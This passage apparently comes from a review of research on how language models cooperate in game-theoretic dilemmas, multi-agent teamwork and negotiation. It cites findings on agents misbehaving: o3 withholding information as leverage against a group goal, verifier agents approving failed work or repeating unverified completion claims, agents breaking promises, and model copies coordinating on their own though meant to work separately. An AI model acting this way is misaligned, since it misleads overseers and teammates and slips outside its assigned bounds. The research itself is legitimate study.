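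The researchers separately asked the models which strategy had the higher average payoff, paying the fair share or paying nothing. Several models answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk rose, but their contributions in the game stayed nearly the same.

The models also responded poorly to their partners. In one test, a model played with five scripted players who never contributed, so the pool could not reach the target of 120 whatever the model did. In another, the five contributed 4 units every round and reached the target without help. The best response in both cases is to contribute nothing, and no model did that. Two kept contributing after the outcome was certain.

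A group can fail by a very small amount. Suppose the risk is 90 per cent and five players pay 2 units in every round, while the sixth does the same until the last round and then pays nothing. The pool ends at 118, which is 2 units short of the target. The five expect 2 units each instead of 20, and the sixth expects 2.2, so it has given up almost 18 units to save 2. Failures of this kind happened when the researchers mixed models that paid exactly the fair share with one that stopped paying at the end. Groups that had overpaid could still reach the target.

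The example also explains why selection gave two different results in this study. The sixth player finished ahead of the other five, as a free-rider in a public goods game does. When the whole simulated population was a single group of six, copying high earners therefore favoured the model that contributed least, and more groups failed. In a larger population that mixed at random, players could also copy members of groups that had reached the target, and the model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk. CoopEval's simulation also compares earnings across many pairings, so its optimistic result might not hold if companies judged an agent only by whether it beat the others in the same game.

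### Longer records and less cooperation

CoopEval showed its players at most a few rounds of history, and an agent with a larger memory should in principle be able to judge a partner better. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of past rounds that players could see from 0 to 80. Copies of the same model played versions of the same four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round. They were prompted to maximise their long-run payoff.

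With seven models and four games, there were 28 combinations. Cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of them and stayed high in the other 10. The prisoner's dilemma had one of the sharpest declines. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, cooperated 99 per cent of the time without written reasoning when it saw one past round, and 25 per cent when it saw 80. The other six models still cooperated every time at 80 rounds. That game flatters them, though, as the results for the trust game show:

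| Model | With reasoning: 2 rounds visible | With reasoning: 80 rounds visible | Without reasoning: 2 rounds visible | Without reasoning: 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93% | 7% | 91% | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Larger models could still stop cooperating. GPT-OSS-120B, with six times as many parameters as GPT-OSS-20B, kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, but its cooperation collapsed in the other three games. In the trust game, written reasoning destroyed cooperation between copies of Llama-3.3-70B, while GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation collapsed with or without it.

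Liu and colleagues then kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced all but the two most recent with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. The content of the record therefore mattered more than its length. One early defection leads to a retaliation, both stay on the record for many rounds, and the models treat them as a reason to keep defecting. A player that sees only the last two rounds soon no longer sees these defections and can start cooperating again. When they paired a player that saw 2 rounds with one that saw 80, the player with the longer record cooperated less.

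Defecting against a partner who has defected for 80 rounds isn't a mistake in itself, because permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The models' mistake was failing to return to cooperation, although another round was almost certain and they would have lost little by making a few cooperative moves compared with the gains from hundreds of rounds of mutual cooperation.

### Competence or willingness

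CoopEval mainly tests competence, because it instructs players to maximise points. When a contract makes cooperation the dominant strategy, a player that defects is failing at that goal. Newer models made this mistake less often than GPT-4o, which supports the view that some cooperative competence comes with general progress. Progress was greatest where a player only had to compare two payoffs, as with a contract. It didn't extend to reputation, where a player has to judge a stranger's past and consider its own standing. Qwen3-30B earned the most under both reputation systems, and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned the least, though the margins of error are wide.

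The collective-risk game has the reverse problem, because its models looked willing to cooperate but didn't adjust to the risk. A cooperation rate would rank a model that always pays the fair share as an excellent partner, even if it wasted half its money when the risk was zero. Several models could say which strategy paid more, so their weakness was in acting on what they knew. Competence includes acting on that knowledge, which a test that only asks a model about the game would miss.

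Reasoning seems to help with the responsiveness that these models lacked. In Liu and colleagues' public goods game, Llama-3.3-70B without written reasoning contributed every time, even when it could see no past rounds. With reasoning, it contributed 3 per cent of the time when it saw no history and every time when it saw at least 10 rounds. A selfish player should behave roughly this way, since players who can't see past moves can't reward or punish them. But the prompt's standard wording said that the other players would see each move, so the model may have been reacting only to an empty record. If it did understand the incentives, reasoning replaced unconditional cooperation with a conditional strategy, which we would expect to reduce cooperation in one-shot games.

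Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, the smallest model in the study, on public goods reasoning that looked ahead to long-run gains. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50 to 100 per cent in the public goods game and from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game, which was not part of the training. Its scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding hardly changed. In these games, this small amount of targeted training increased cooperation more than moving from GPT-OSS-20B to GPT-OSS-120B did.

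The researchers selected the training examples for their style of reasoning, not for the final choice, but 98 per cent of the examples ended in cooperation. The model may have learned to look ahead, or just to cooperate. Because its partners in these games were copies of itself, these two possibilities would look the same. Playing it against a partner that always defects would help to tell them apart, because a player that looks ahead would eventually stop cooperating.

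## Whether helpfulness training or scale makes language models cooperate

Training on forward-looking reasoning raised Mistral-7B's cooperation by 50 points or more and barely changed its general ability. Some people think most cooperation in language models similarly comes from training chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, which leads them to give the cooperative answer in a dilemma. If so, other training could remove that cooperation, for instance by rewarding an agent for profit. Others think cooperation comes with scale, because larger models learn more from what people have written about trust and fairness, or better predict what they would lose by defecting.

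### Twenty-five models from seven developers

The main evidence that training determines whether models cooperate comes from Affonso, who ran 51,906 trials. The 25 models coordinated about equally well and were fairly close in strategic depth, meaning how many steps ahead they reason in games such as the centipede game, but their cooperation rates differed 48-fold. Affonso calls these prisoner's dilemma rates in the overview, but a supplementary table lists them as averages over ten games. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and the others include public goods games and a shared-resource game.

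The table shows these averages for the three developers with the most models, in order of release.

| Developer | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 39.8% | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0%, Opus 4.5: 70.4%, Opus 4.6: 71.5%, Sonnet 4.6: 70.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5%, GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1%, GPT-5 Mini: 6.3%, GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% | GPT-4.1: 53.7%, GPT-5.3: 23.0%, GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
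| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3%, 2.5 Flash: 28.5%, 3 Flash: 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2%, 3.1 Pro: 35.7% |

GPT-5 Mini cooperated only an eighth as much as GPT-4o Mini, while cooperation in Google's Flash models rose nearly sevenfold over roughly the same period. Both companies' models were becoming more capable, so general progress can't explain both trends. Affonso attributes them to changes in how each company trains its models.

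The trends are less consistent among the larger models. GPT-5.3 cooperated less than half as often as GPT-4.1, and GPT-5.4 recovered most of the drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate was 20 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's.

Extended reasoning made little difference in these repeated games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without it and 39.3 per cent with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without it and 26.5 per cent with it. This comparison is fairly clean because the underlying model stays the same.

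### Is it the developer or the size?

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size, reasoning or generation does. Affonso compared averages without running a formal test, and most of the difference between developers is between Anthropic and the rest. The listed cooperation rates average 60 per cent for Anthropic, 35 for Google, 34 for DeepSeek and 30 for OpenAI, but the rates of OpenAI's models differ by up to 52 points.

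In the same figures, model size accounts for the variation in cooperation about as well as the developer does. Among the 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the developer accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation, and dividing the models into the nine larger ones and the eleven others accounts for about 38 per cent.

Affonso also reports evidence that scale increases cooperation. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 30 points more than its small ones, and GPT-5.4 cooperated far more than GPT-5 Mini. Affonso suggests that larger models have more capacity to represent the cooperative norms in their training text.

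But the larger models also had different partners. They played only scripted strategies, such as tit-for-tat and always cooperating, and only once per combination of game and strategy. The 16 other models also played one another, and several of them rarely cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 72 per cent of rounds, and Claude Haiku 4.5's in only 50 per cent.

| | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
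|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperates | 68.5% | 5.1% |

At these rates, Haiku would have cooperated in about 51 per cent of rounds after the first, instead of 37, if it had met as many cooperative moves as Opus did. The gap between them would then have been about 17 points instead of 31. This correction may be too large, because a player that cooperates gets more cooperation from partners like tit-for-tat. Still, differences in the partners' behaviour could account for up to half of the apparent effect of size among Anthropic's models.

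GPT-5.4's recovery is harder to explain by model size. After a partner cooperated, GPT-5.4 cooperated 64.8 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 10.5 per cent. But GPT-5.3, which is in the same larger tier as GPT-5.4, cooperated only 34.0 per cent of the time, so something other than size changed between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

Affonso did not vary developer and size independently, and couldn't have done so with commercial products. Each new generation also brought new training data and methods, so a trend across generations could come from any of these changes. The study is a preprint by one author and contains some inconsistencies. For example, the supplement gives Anthropic an average of 55.2 per cent, but the rates listed for its six models average 60.2. Errors of this size would not erase the large differences, but they might change a ranking of causes.

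### What happens in the last round

The models knew that the games lasted ten rounds, so a player who cared only about points had no reason to cooperate in the tenth. People still cooperate in the last round about 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the experiments Affonso cites.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
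| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso sorts the models into three types. Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating at the end, which might mean that it values cooperation for its own sake. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated until the last round, when it always defected, as a player would if it cooperated only to keep its partner's goodwill. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated.

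An agreeable model should keep cooperating with partners who take advantage of it, but Opus almost always answered a defection with a defection. A player that copies its partner's last move and never counts the rounds would also cooperate at the end of the game, and Affonso accepts that the experiment can't distinguish this from a real preference for cooperation. GPT-4o Mini looks more like an agreeable model, because it cooperated 18.3 per cent of the time after a partner defected. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), GPT-3.5 similarly cooperated in 20 to 40 per cent of rounds with opponents that defected more often than not, though it didn't always cooperate even with an opponent that did.

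A partner who knows the pattern could exploit it. Anyone in a fixed-term contract with Gemini 3 Pro should expect it to defect on the last day, and a rational partner would then defect the day before.

### Why the same models defect when they meet only once

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash appear in both Affonso's study and CoopEval. In Affonso's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 69.0 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8 per cent, while in CoopEval the newer models defected in one-shot games. The two findings are compatible because the models faced different tasks in the two studies.

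One difference that could explain the results is that Affonso's games lasted ten rounds. Consistent with this, Gemini 3 Pro defected every time in the last round, when nobody could retaliate.

Not every model cooperates more when it keeps the same partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models (2026)* compared people with several models whose weights anyone can download. People cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions, and Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50 per cent) than with a fixed one (28 per cent). Models like these would also look cooperative in a one-shot test, but their cooperation would be a habit rather than a response to the situation.

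The goal stated in the prompt also seems to matter. CoopEval's prompts tell the model to maximise its own points, whereas Affonso's sample prompt states no goal. That prompt lists the payoffs, the number of rounds and the history, then asks for a choice. Affonso planned to test different goals but didn't do so at scale.

Results for GPT-4o suggest how much a model's stated goal could affect whether it cooperates. It contributed in 96 per cent of the one-shot public goods games that Li and Shirado ran, but in only about a fifth of its decisions in CoopEval's unmodified version. The incentive to free-ride was the same in both, since each point contributed returned half a point to the contributor. Li and Shirado left the goal open, unlike CoopEval. The studies also differed in wording and group size (four players against three), so the goal may not account for the whole gap.

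Prompts can also change how models rank. Llama-3.3-70B contributed more than any other model in the seven-player public goods game with punishment, but was among the least cooperative in Affonso's study, at 19.9 per cent. It cooperated more often after a partner defected (22.2 per cent) than after a partner cooperated (14.3 per cent). A cooperation rate therefore describes a model under a particular prompt, and neither training nor scale could explain why the same model's rate differs between two prompts.

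### The same model before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with its own post-trained versions tests the agreeableness view more directly. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *The Memory Curse*, did this for seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each family, it tested the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a later version trained on people's preferences or on a reward. Copies of the same version played one another for 200 rounds. The prompts specified a 99 per cent chance of another round and told the models to maximise their long-run payoff.

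On average, the base models cooperated most, the opposite of what we would expect if helpfulness training were the source of cooperation. When models could see up to 40 past rounds, the base models cooperated most in all six games where players choose between a cooperative and a selfish action. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where three players can each give up some of their own payoff to benefit the others, the base models cooperated 54 per cent of the time, the versions trained on examples 14 per cent, and the final versions 10 per cent.

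Model families differ greatly, which the averages don't show. The table shows how often the models contributed in the public goods game, averaged over the payoffs that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Model family | Base model | After training on examples | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 100% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| Llama/Tülu-3-8B | 98% | 38% | 30% |
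| Mistral/Zephyr-7B | 48% | 54% | 89% |
| InternLM2-7B | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 10% | 7% | 13% |

Four of the seven model families contributed more after all their post-training than before it, but the average contribution fell because three base models had contributed almost every time. In the shared resource game, all seven families cooperated less after post-training.

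The base models' cooperation may not reflect much understanding. Their contributions hardly changed when contributing cost more, and in the three-player prisoner's dilemma they cooperated 54 per cent of the time whether a donation gave others 2.4 or 1.1 times its cost. A base model continues a text, so if the record repeats the same move, the model may just repeat it too.

Post-trained models reacted more to the payoffs than base models did. As contributing to the public good became less rewarding, their contributions fell by about 10 points, compared with 3 for the base models. Some of the apparent loss of cooperation is therefore greater responsiveness to payoffs, but a selfish player who responded well would not have defected this much. Under the threshold formula for repeated games, selfish players can sustain cooperation in the least favourable version of the public goods game if the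 chance of another round is at least 75 per cent, and the prompt set it at 99 per cent.

Post-training also made cooperation fall more when the models saw a longer history. When the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 40, cooperation across the six games fell by about 1 point in the base models, 8 in the versions trained on examples and 11 in the final versions. Most of the change came with the training on examples, before any training on preferences or rewards.

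In two games, the later training made models more cooperative in single decisions but not in repeated play. In a single public goods decision, the final versions contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the versions trained only on examples, but this lead disappeared over 200 rounds. In a game where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, the final versions volunteered slightly more often in a single decision but 7 points less often in repeated play. A developer who tests only single decisions could therefore wrongly conclude that this training had made a model more cooperative overall.

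*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) measures which answer a network favours at each of its layers. In the prisoner's dilemma, the base version of Llama-3-8B leaned towards cooperating from the middle layers, and this preference rose to about 99 per cent and stayed there. The instruction-trained version shifted back towards defecting in its last layer. In this model, instruction training restrained a tendency to cooperate that came from learning to predict text.

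This evidence weakens the idea that helpfulness training creates cooperation from nothing. It also complicates Affonso's account, which attributes models' shared rationality to learning from similar text and their differences in cooperation to post-training. The base models in the table ranged from 10 to 100 per cent, so some of the differences between developers could begin before post-training. But all these models are small, and large commercial models go through much more extensive post-training. The results don't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more or less than its own base version would.

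### Training on selfish and shared rewards

The other half of the agreeableness view, that training can remove cooperation, has better support. DeepSeekMath's contributions fell from 36 to 4 per cent between its second and third versions, after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems that involved no other players. The model may have come to treat every question as an exercise with a selfish solution, but one case can't establish this, and reward training had mixed effects in the other model families.

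A developer can also train directly on social dilemmas. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trains one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning in several ways. One is a standard method called GRPO. Another is GRPO with each agent rewarded for the players' combined total. A third, Advantage Alignment, comes from research on learners that account for how their partners learn.

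In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned almost as much as full cooperation would give when they played one another or a partner that always cooperated. They defected against a partner that always defected. In a negotiation game that depends on trust, they cooperated with agents trained on the combined reward and avoided exploitation by the standard GRPO agents. The researchers repeated the training from eight random starting points. Every agent began as the same model, so training alone, not size, explains why some were safe partners and others were not.

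This kind of cooperation is also more useful than unconditional cooperation, because an agent that always cooperates loses out when it meets a selfish one, as Melting Pot's prosocial agents did. However, the result comes from one small model in a few games, and the partners included agents from the same training programme.

The choice of reward affects other social skills too. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) covers games such as Avalon, where players must work out who is secretly on the other side. Reinforcement learning made agents better at inferring hidden roles and predicting what others would do. They learned to steer other players' votes when they were explicitly rewarded for it. A company that rewards its agents only for profit could likewise end up with agents that read their partners well and use that against them.

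### How to separate training from scale

Small models can be as cooperative as large ones. In *M-CARE* (2026), two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B, cooperated with copies of themselves in every round of ten matches, as Claude Sonnet did. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, reached mutual cooperation in only 52.8 per cent of rounds. The samples are small, but the results are hard to reconcile with size being the main cause. The paper calls for tests that compare base and post-trained versions of the same model, and *Coopshift* has since reported such tests on small models.

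To separate the effects of scale and training, researchers could take base models of several sizes that learned from the same text and give copies of each one different kinds of post-training, such as helpfulness training, reinforcement learning on mathematics and reinforcement learning on an agent's own profit. If scale produces cooperation, larger models should cooperate more under every kind of post-training, and also before any post-training. If training produces it, models with the same training should cooperate about equally at every size. Both could also contribute, for instance if larger models learn more from the same helpfulness training.

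To separate the effects of helpfulness training and scale, researchers would need to give all the models the same scripted partners and the same prompts, with the goal stated. Measuring only the cooperation rate wouldn't be enough, because a model can cooperate often while ignoring the payoffs, as the base models did. The researchers would also have to vary the chance of another round and include partners that always defect, to see whether larger models cooperate more when it gives them a higher payoff and less when it doesn't.

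Giving models of different sizes the same training is hard. Developers often train small models on answers written by larger ones, so a small model's behavior may reflect a large model's training. Outside researchers can run the experiment on open models that come in several sizes, but only the developers have the base versions of the largest commercial models.

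## Teamwork when nobody has a reason to refuse

A model that defects in a public goods game may be acting in its own interest. When helping has no downside and everyone wants the same result, selfishness doesn't explain a refusal, and a team should succeed if its members are skilled enough. Much office work is like this. For example, forwarding a file has no downside for the sender and may let a colleague finish a report.

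In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) turned this situation into a game for ten copies of the same language model. The game divides 100 pieces of information among the agents and gives each agent two tasks, each of which needs four particular pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. In each of 20 rounds, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times. A sender keeps a copy of whatever it sends, so it loses nothing by sharing. Each finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, but the prompt tells every agent to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole group.

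An agent that asks for its missing pieces in one round can submit both of its tasks in the next, and then receives two new ones. Each pair of tasks therefore takes two rounds, so over 20 rounds an agent can finish 20 tasks and the group can finish 200. A simple program that followed this routine averaged 204 tasks, because pieces spread over time and agents sometimes already held what a new task needed.

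The program shares only when asked, so 204 isn't the true maximum. If every agent sent everything it had to all the others in the first round, nobody would need to ask again. Each agent could then submit two tasks in each of the remaining 19 rounds, for a total of 380. But 204 is a reasonable standard for agents that share on request, and the table gives scores as percentages of it.

| Model | No help | Requests automated | Replies automated | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus |
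|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

Without help, the models' scores had almost no correlation with general capability (r = 0.16). Yadav and colleagues measured capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. With only eight models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so general capability might still help a lot, or do harm. More capable models don't always do better, though. OpenAI's o3 finished a third as many tasks as the less capable o3-mini, a far larger difference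 than the variation between runs.

### Unwilling or overwhelmed?

To find out why models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece for the agents, and the models only had to reply and submit. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the models only had to ask and submit. o3 reached 15 per cent with requests automated and 95 per cent with replies automated. It could clearly work out what it needed and finish its tasks, so its main fault was in sharing. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but asked for too little.

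The notes the agents wrote to themselves each round support this reading of o3. About 39 per cent of o3's notes contained phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, while none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's did. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game has no market. o3 had been instructed to maximise the group's revenue, whereas holding out for a trade might make sense for an agent that cares only about its own.

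Refusal to share is a poor explanation for o3-mini's results. Its score fell from 50 to 17 per cent when software took over the asking. A model that refused to share would have gained nothing from the extra requests, but it wouldn't have lost two thirds of its output. When o3-mini played without help, it answered 95 per cent of requests, and only 0.1 per cent of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage. The automated requests may have swamped it, since messages per finished task rose from about 4 to 23. Even o3 submitted only 43 per cent of the tasks for which it already held all four pieces when requests were automatic, compared with all of them when replies were automatic, and refusal to share doesn't explain that difference. The automated requests therefore also test a model's skill at handling many incoming messages.

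Yadav and colleagues then tried some simple remedies. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of the value of a task, raised o3's output by 191 per cent, from 34 tasks to 100. This is good evidence that o3 had been holding back, because the bonus changed only the reward for sharing. An explicit protocol told agents to request everything they needed, send what others asked for and submit finished tasks immediately. It raised o3's output by 83 per cent and doubled GPT-5 mini's.

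They recommend the protocol for models that lack skill and the bonus for models that withhold, but the results don't fit this neatly. GPT-5 mini scored poorly at sharing, yet the protocol helped it more than the bonus did, perhaps because one of the protocol's three steps is an order to share. Neither helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 much, which had cooperated well from the start.

Larger groups did worse relative to what was possible. With 20 agents, the simple program finished 400 tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 79 to 73 per cent. Twenty copies of DeepSeek-R1 finished no more tasks than ten.

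### Two halves of a maze

Each agent in this game had its own revenue figure, which may have encouraged rivalry. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which two agents can only succeed or fail together. Each sees a map of the same small maze with a different half of the squares hidden. They have to find a route from start to finish by talking, and both must agree to every move. To measure ability without teamwork, the researchers also gave a single agent both half-maps.

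Almost all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than alone. Some drop was likely, since splitting the map gives a pair no advantage except a second opinion, but its size varied greatly. Larger models and reasoning models tended to do better in pairs, which supports the view that teamwork improves with general capability. There were exceptions, such as Grok 3, which did worse than the smaller Grok 3 mini. Distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model, lost the most. Distillation may preserve the ability to solve a maze better than the ability to explain one.

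Many failures came from misunderstandings that a careful opening message would have prevented. Two copies of Grok 3 exchanged coordinates, but one gave the row first and the other the column. Neither noticed, because the start and finish each had identical row and column numbers. When o3 opened a conversation, it defined a coordinate system, described what it could see and asked for the missing squares. GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the map's symbols meant in its opening message.

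When o3 and GPT-4.1 mini worked together, they covered 77 per cent of the distance to the exit on average if o3 spoke first and 62 per cent if GPT-4.1 mini did. When GPT-4.1 mini spoke first, o3 partly copied its vaguer style. Two weaker models also did much better when o3 wrote the first message and they continued without it. Bringing o3 in after two weak models had begun helped much less.

o3 was therefore a good communicator in the maze and among the worst teammates in Yadav and colleagues' game. The two tasks differ in many ways, but one plausible reason is that the maze gave it nothing to bargain over. This is also what one would expect if communication improves with general capability while willingness to share depends on something else.

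Agents can also communicate better by sharing how confident they are. If one agent is 90 per cent sure that the pair should go left and another is 51 per cent sure, a message that only proposes "left" hides the difference. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) had agents send probabilities instead. This helped when the probabilities were calibrated, meaning, for example, that moves rated 70 per cent likely to be right were right about 70 per cent of the time. Asking language models to state their probabilities was often no better than having them name a move, but decisions improved consistently when the researchers used a statistical adjustment to correct the stated probabilities before giving them to the agents.

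### Coding agents in pairs

The tasks in *CooperBench* are closer to commercial work. Two agents each add a different feature to the same program. The features are compatible, but the agents usually have to change overlapping code. Each agent works on its own copy of the program and can message the other but can't see its edits. Software then combines the two copies and tests both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about a quarter of the 652 tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features.

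The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced clashes between edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents carefully divided up the lines of code but never discussed what values their code should use, so the combined program failed. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 69 per cent with two agents to 47 with three and 30 with four.

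The researchers read 50 failed attempts and sorted them by cause. In 42 per cent, an agent knew its partner's plan but acted as if the partner wouldn't carry it out. In 32 per cent, agents broke promises or made promises that their partners couldn't check, and in 26 per cent they failed to communicate, for instance by leaving a question unanswered. These causes closely match understanding, commitment and communication, three of the four abilities that Dafoe and colleagues thought cooperation requires. The commitment problem arose without any conflict of interest, because an agent that couldn't see its partner's copy had to trust its partner's report that the work was done.

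A later test suggests that a more capable model doesn't remove the gap. *Relic* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the tasks. A single agent succeeded in 26, an ordinary pair in 13, and a pair using Relic, a system that organises the agents' work, in 28. All three used the same model, so better organisation closed the gap without any gain in capability or further training. But the sample is small, and the system's own developers ran the test.

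*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in teams of three. A planner reads the full requirements, an executor writes the code, and a verifier decides whether to approve it. The software prevents each agent from doing the others' jobs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 38 per cent in a team and 36 per cent alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20 points higher in a team than alone, and GPT-5.4 Mini scored 4 points lower. In a separate test with Gemini 3 Flash, teams beat the single agent by about 16 points on the fifth of tasks where it had scored lowest, but trailed it by 7 to 10 points on the easier tasks.

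Some of this pattern may be chance. If a single agent fails a task through bad luck, a second attempt will usually look better, whether a team or the same agent makes it. The verifiers' results are harder to explain by chance. When they gave a verdict on work that failed the automatic tests, they approved it 49 per cent of the time. Some approved without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that the work was finished. Removing the verifier raised the average score.

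### The newest models

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of recent models. The model does three versions of each of the 240 tasks, first alone with all the information, then in a team where everything goes smoothly, and then in a team where a scripted teammate causes a problem. For example, the teammate may know the deciding fact without realising it matters, so the model has to ask. The researchers score a model only on tasks it can solve alone, so a low score reflects poor teamwork rather than an inability to do the task.

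All 18 models lost between 20 and 47 points when the teammate caused a problem. Gemini 4 Argon with extra reasoning had the best score, 82 out of 100. The table shows some of the scores at each model's default reasoning setting.

| Developer | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon: 76.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 51.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: 76.5 | GPT-6 Luna: 43.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5: 71.0 | Claude Haiku 5.5: 51.7 |
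| DeepSeek | V4 Pro: 39.4 | V4.1 Flash: 50.8 |

Wu and colleagues stress that general capability doesn't guarantee good teamwork, since models of almost equal capability differ by up to 11 points in teamwork. But across their 18 models, the number of tasks a model solves alone correlates strongly with its teamwork score (about 0.83, and 0.76 without the weakest model). This is much better evidence of a trend than Yadav and colleagues' results from eight older models. On the tasks that require asking a teammate for information, GPT-6 Astra scored 91 and GPT-6 Luna scored 20.

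The correlation doesn't show that teamwork improved automatically with capability, because developers may have trained their best models specifically to work with other agents. More reasoning by the same model added at most 5.7 points, far less than the gaps between large and small models. In *OmniGameArena* (2026), a set of video games for AI agents, models also ranked the same in two cooperative games as they did when playing alone. Even the best pair, two copies of GPT-5.5, scored only 0.37 and 0.18 out of 1. These scores are weaker evidence about teamwork than Wu and colleagues' scores, because they also depend on how well the pair plays the game itself.

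Capable agents can also coordinate without being told to. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that many copies of one OpenAI system had organised themselves into a joint effort, though the copies were meant to work separately.

The strongest models in Wu and colleagues' test almost always refused a teammate's unsafe shortcut and reported misconduct. They did worst when a teammate pressed for a particular split and threatened to leave, reaching the best deal for the team in only 14 per cent of those cases.

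## Whether stronger negotiators enlarge the gain or take more of it

The models in Wu and colleagues' test did worst when a teammate insisted on a particular split. In a sale, the two sides argue mostly about the split. Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer. If they trade, they gain 60 between them, whatever the price. A more skilled seller might raise the price from 70 to 90, which shifts 20 from the buyer to the seller and leaves the total gain unchanged.

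A skilled negotiator can also complete a sale that would have fallen through, or find better terms. If delivery is worth 15 to the buyer and costs the seller 5, including it in the deal raises the joint gain to 70.

| Outcome | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at 70 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Sale at 90 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Sale at 80, with delivery | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |

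A selling agent can earn more profit by closing more deals or by getting more out of each one, so researchers need to measure the two separately.

### Haggling over price

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over real electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's and seller's agents both knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. They negotiated only the price, for up to 30 rounds, so better negotiators could enlarge the joint gain only by closing worthwhile deals.

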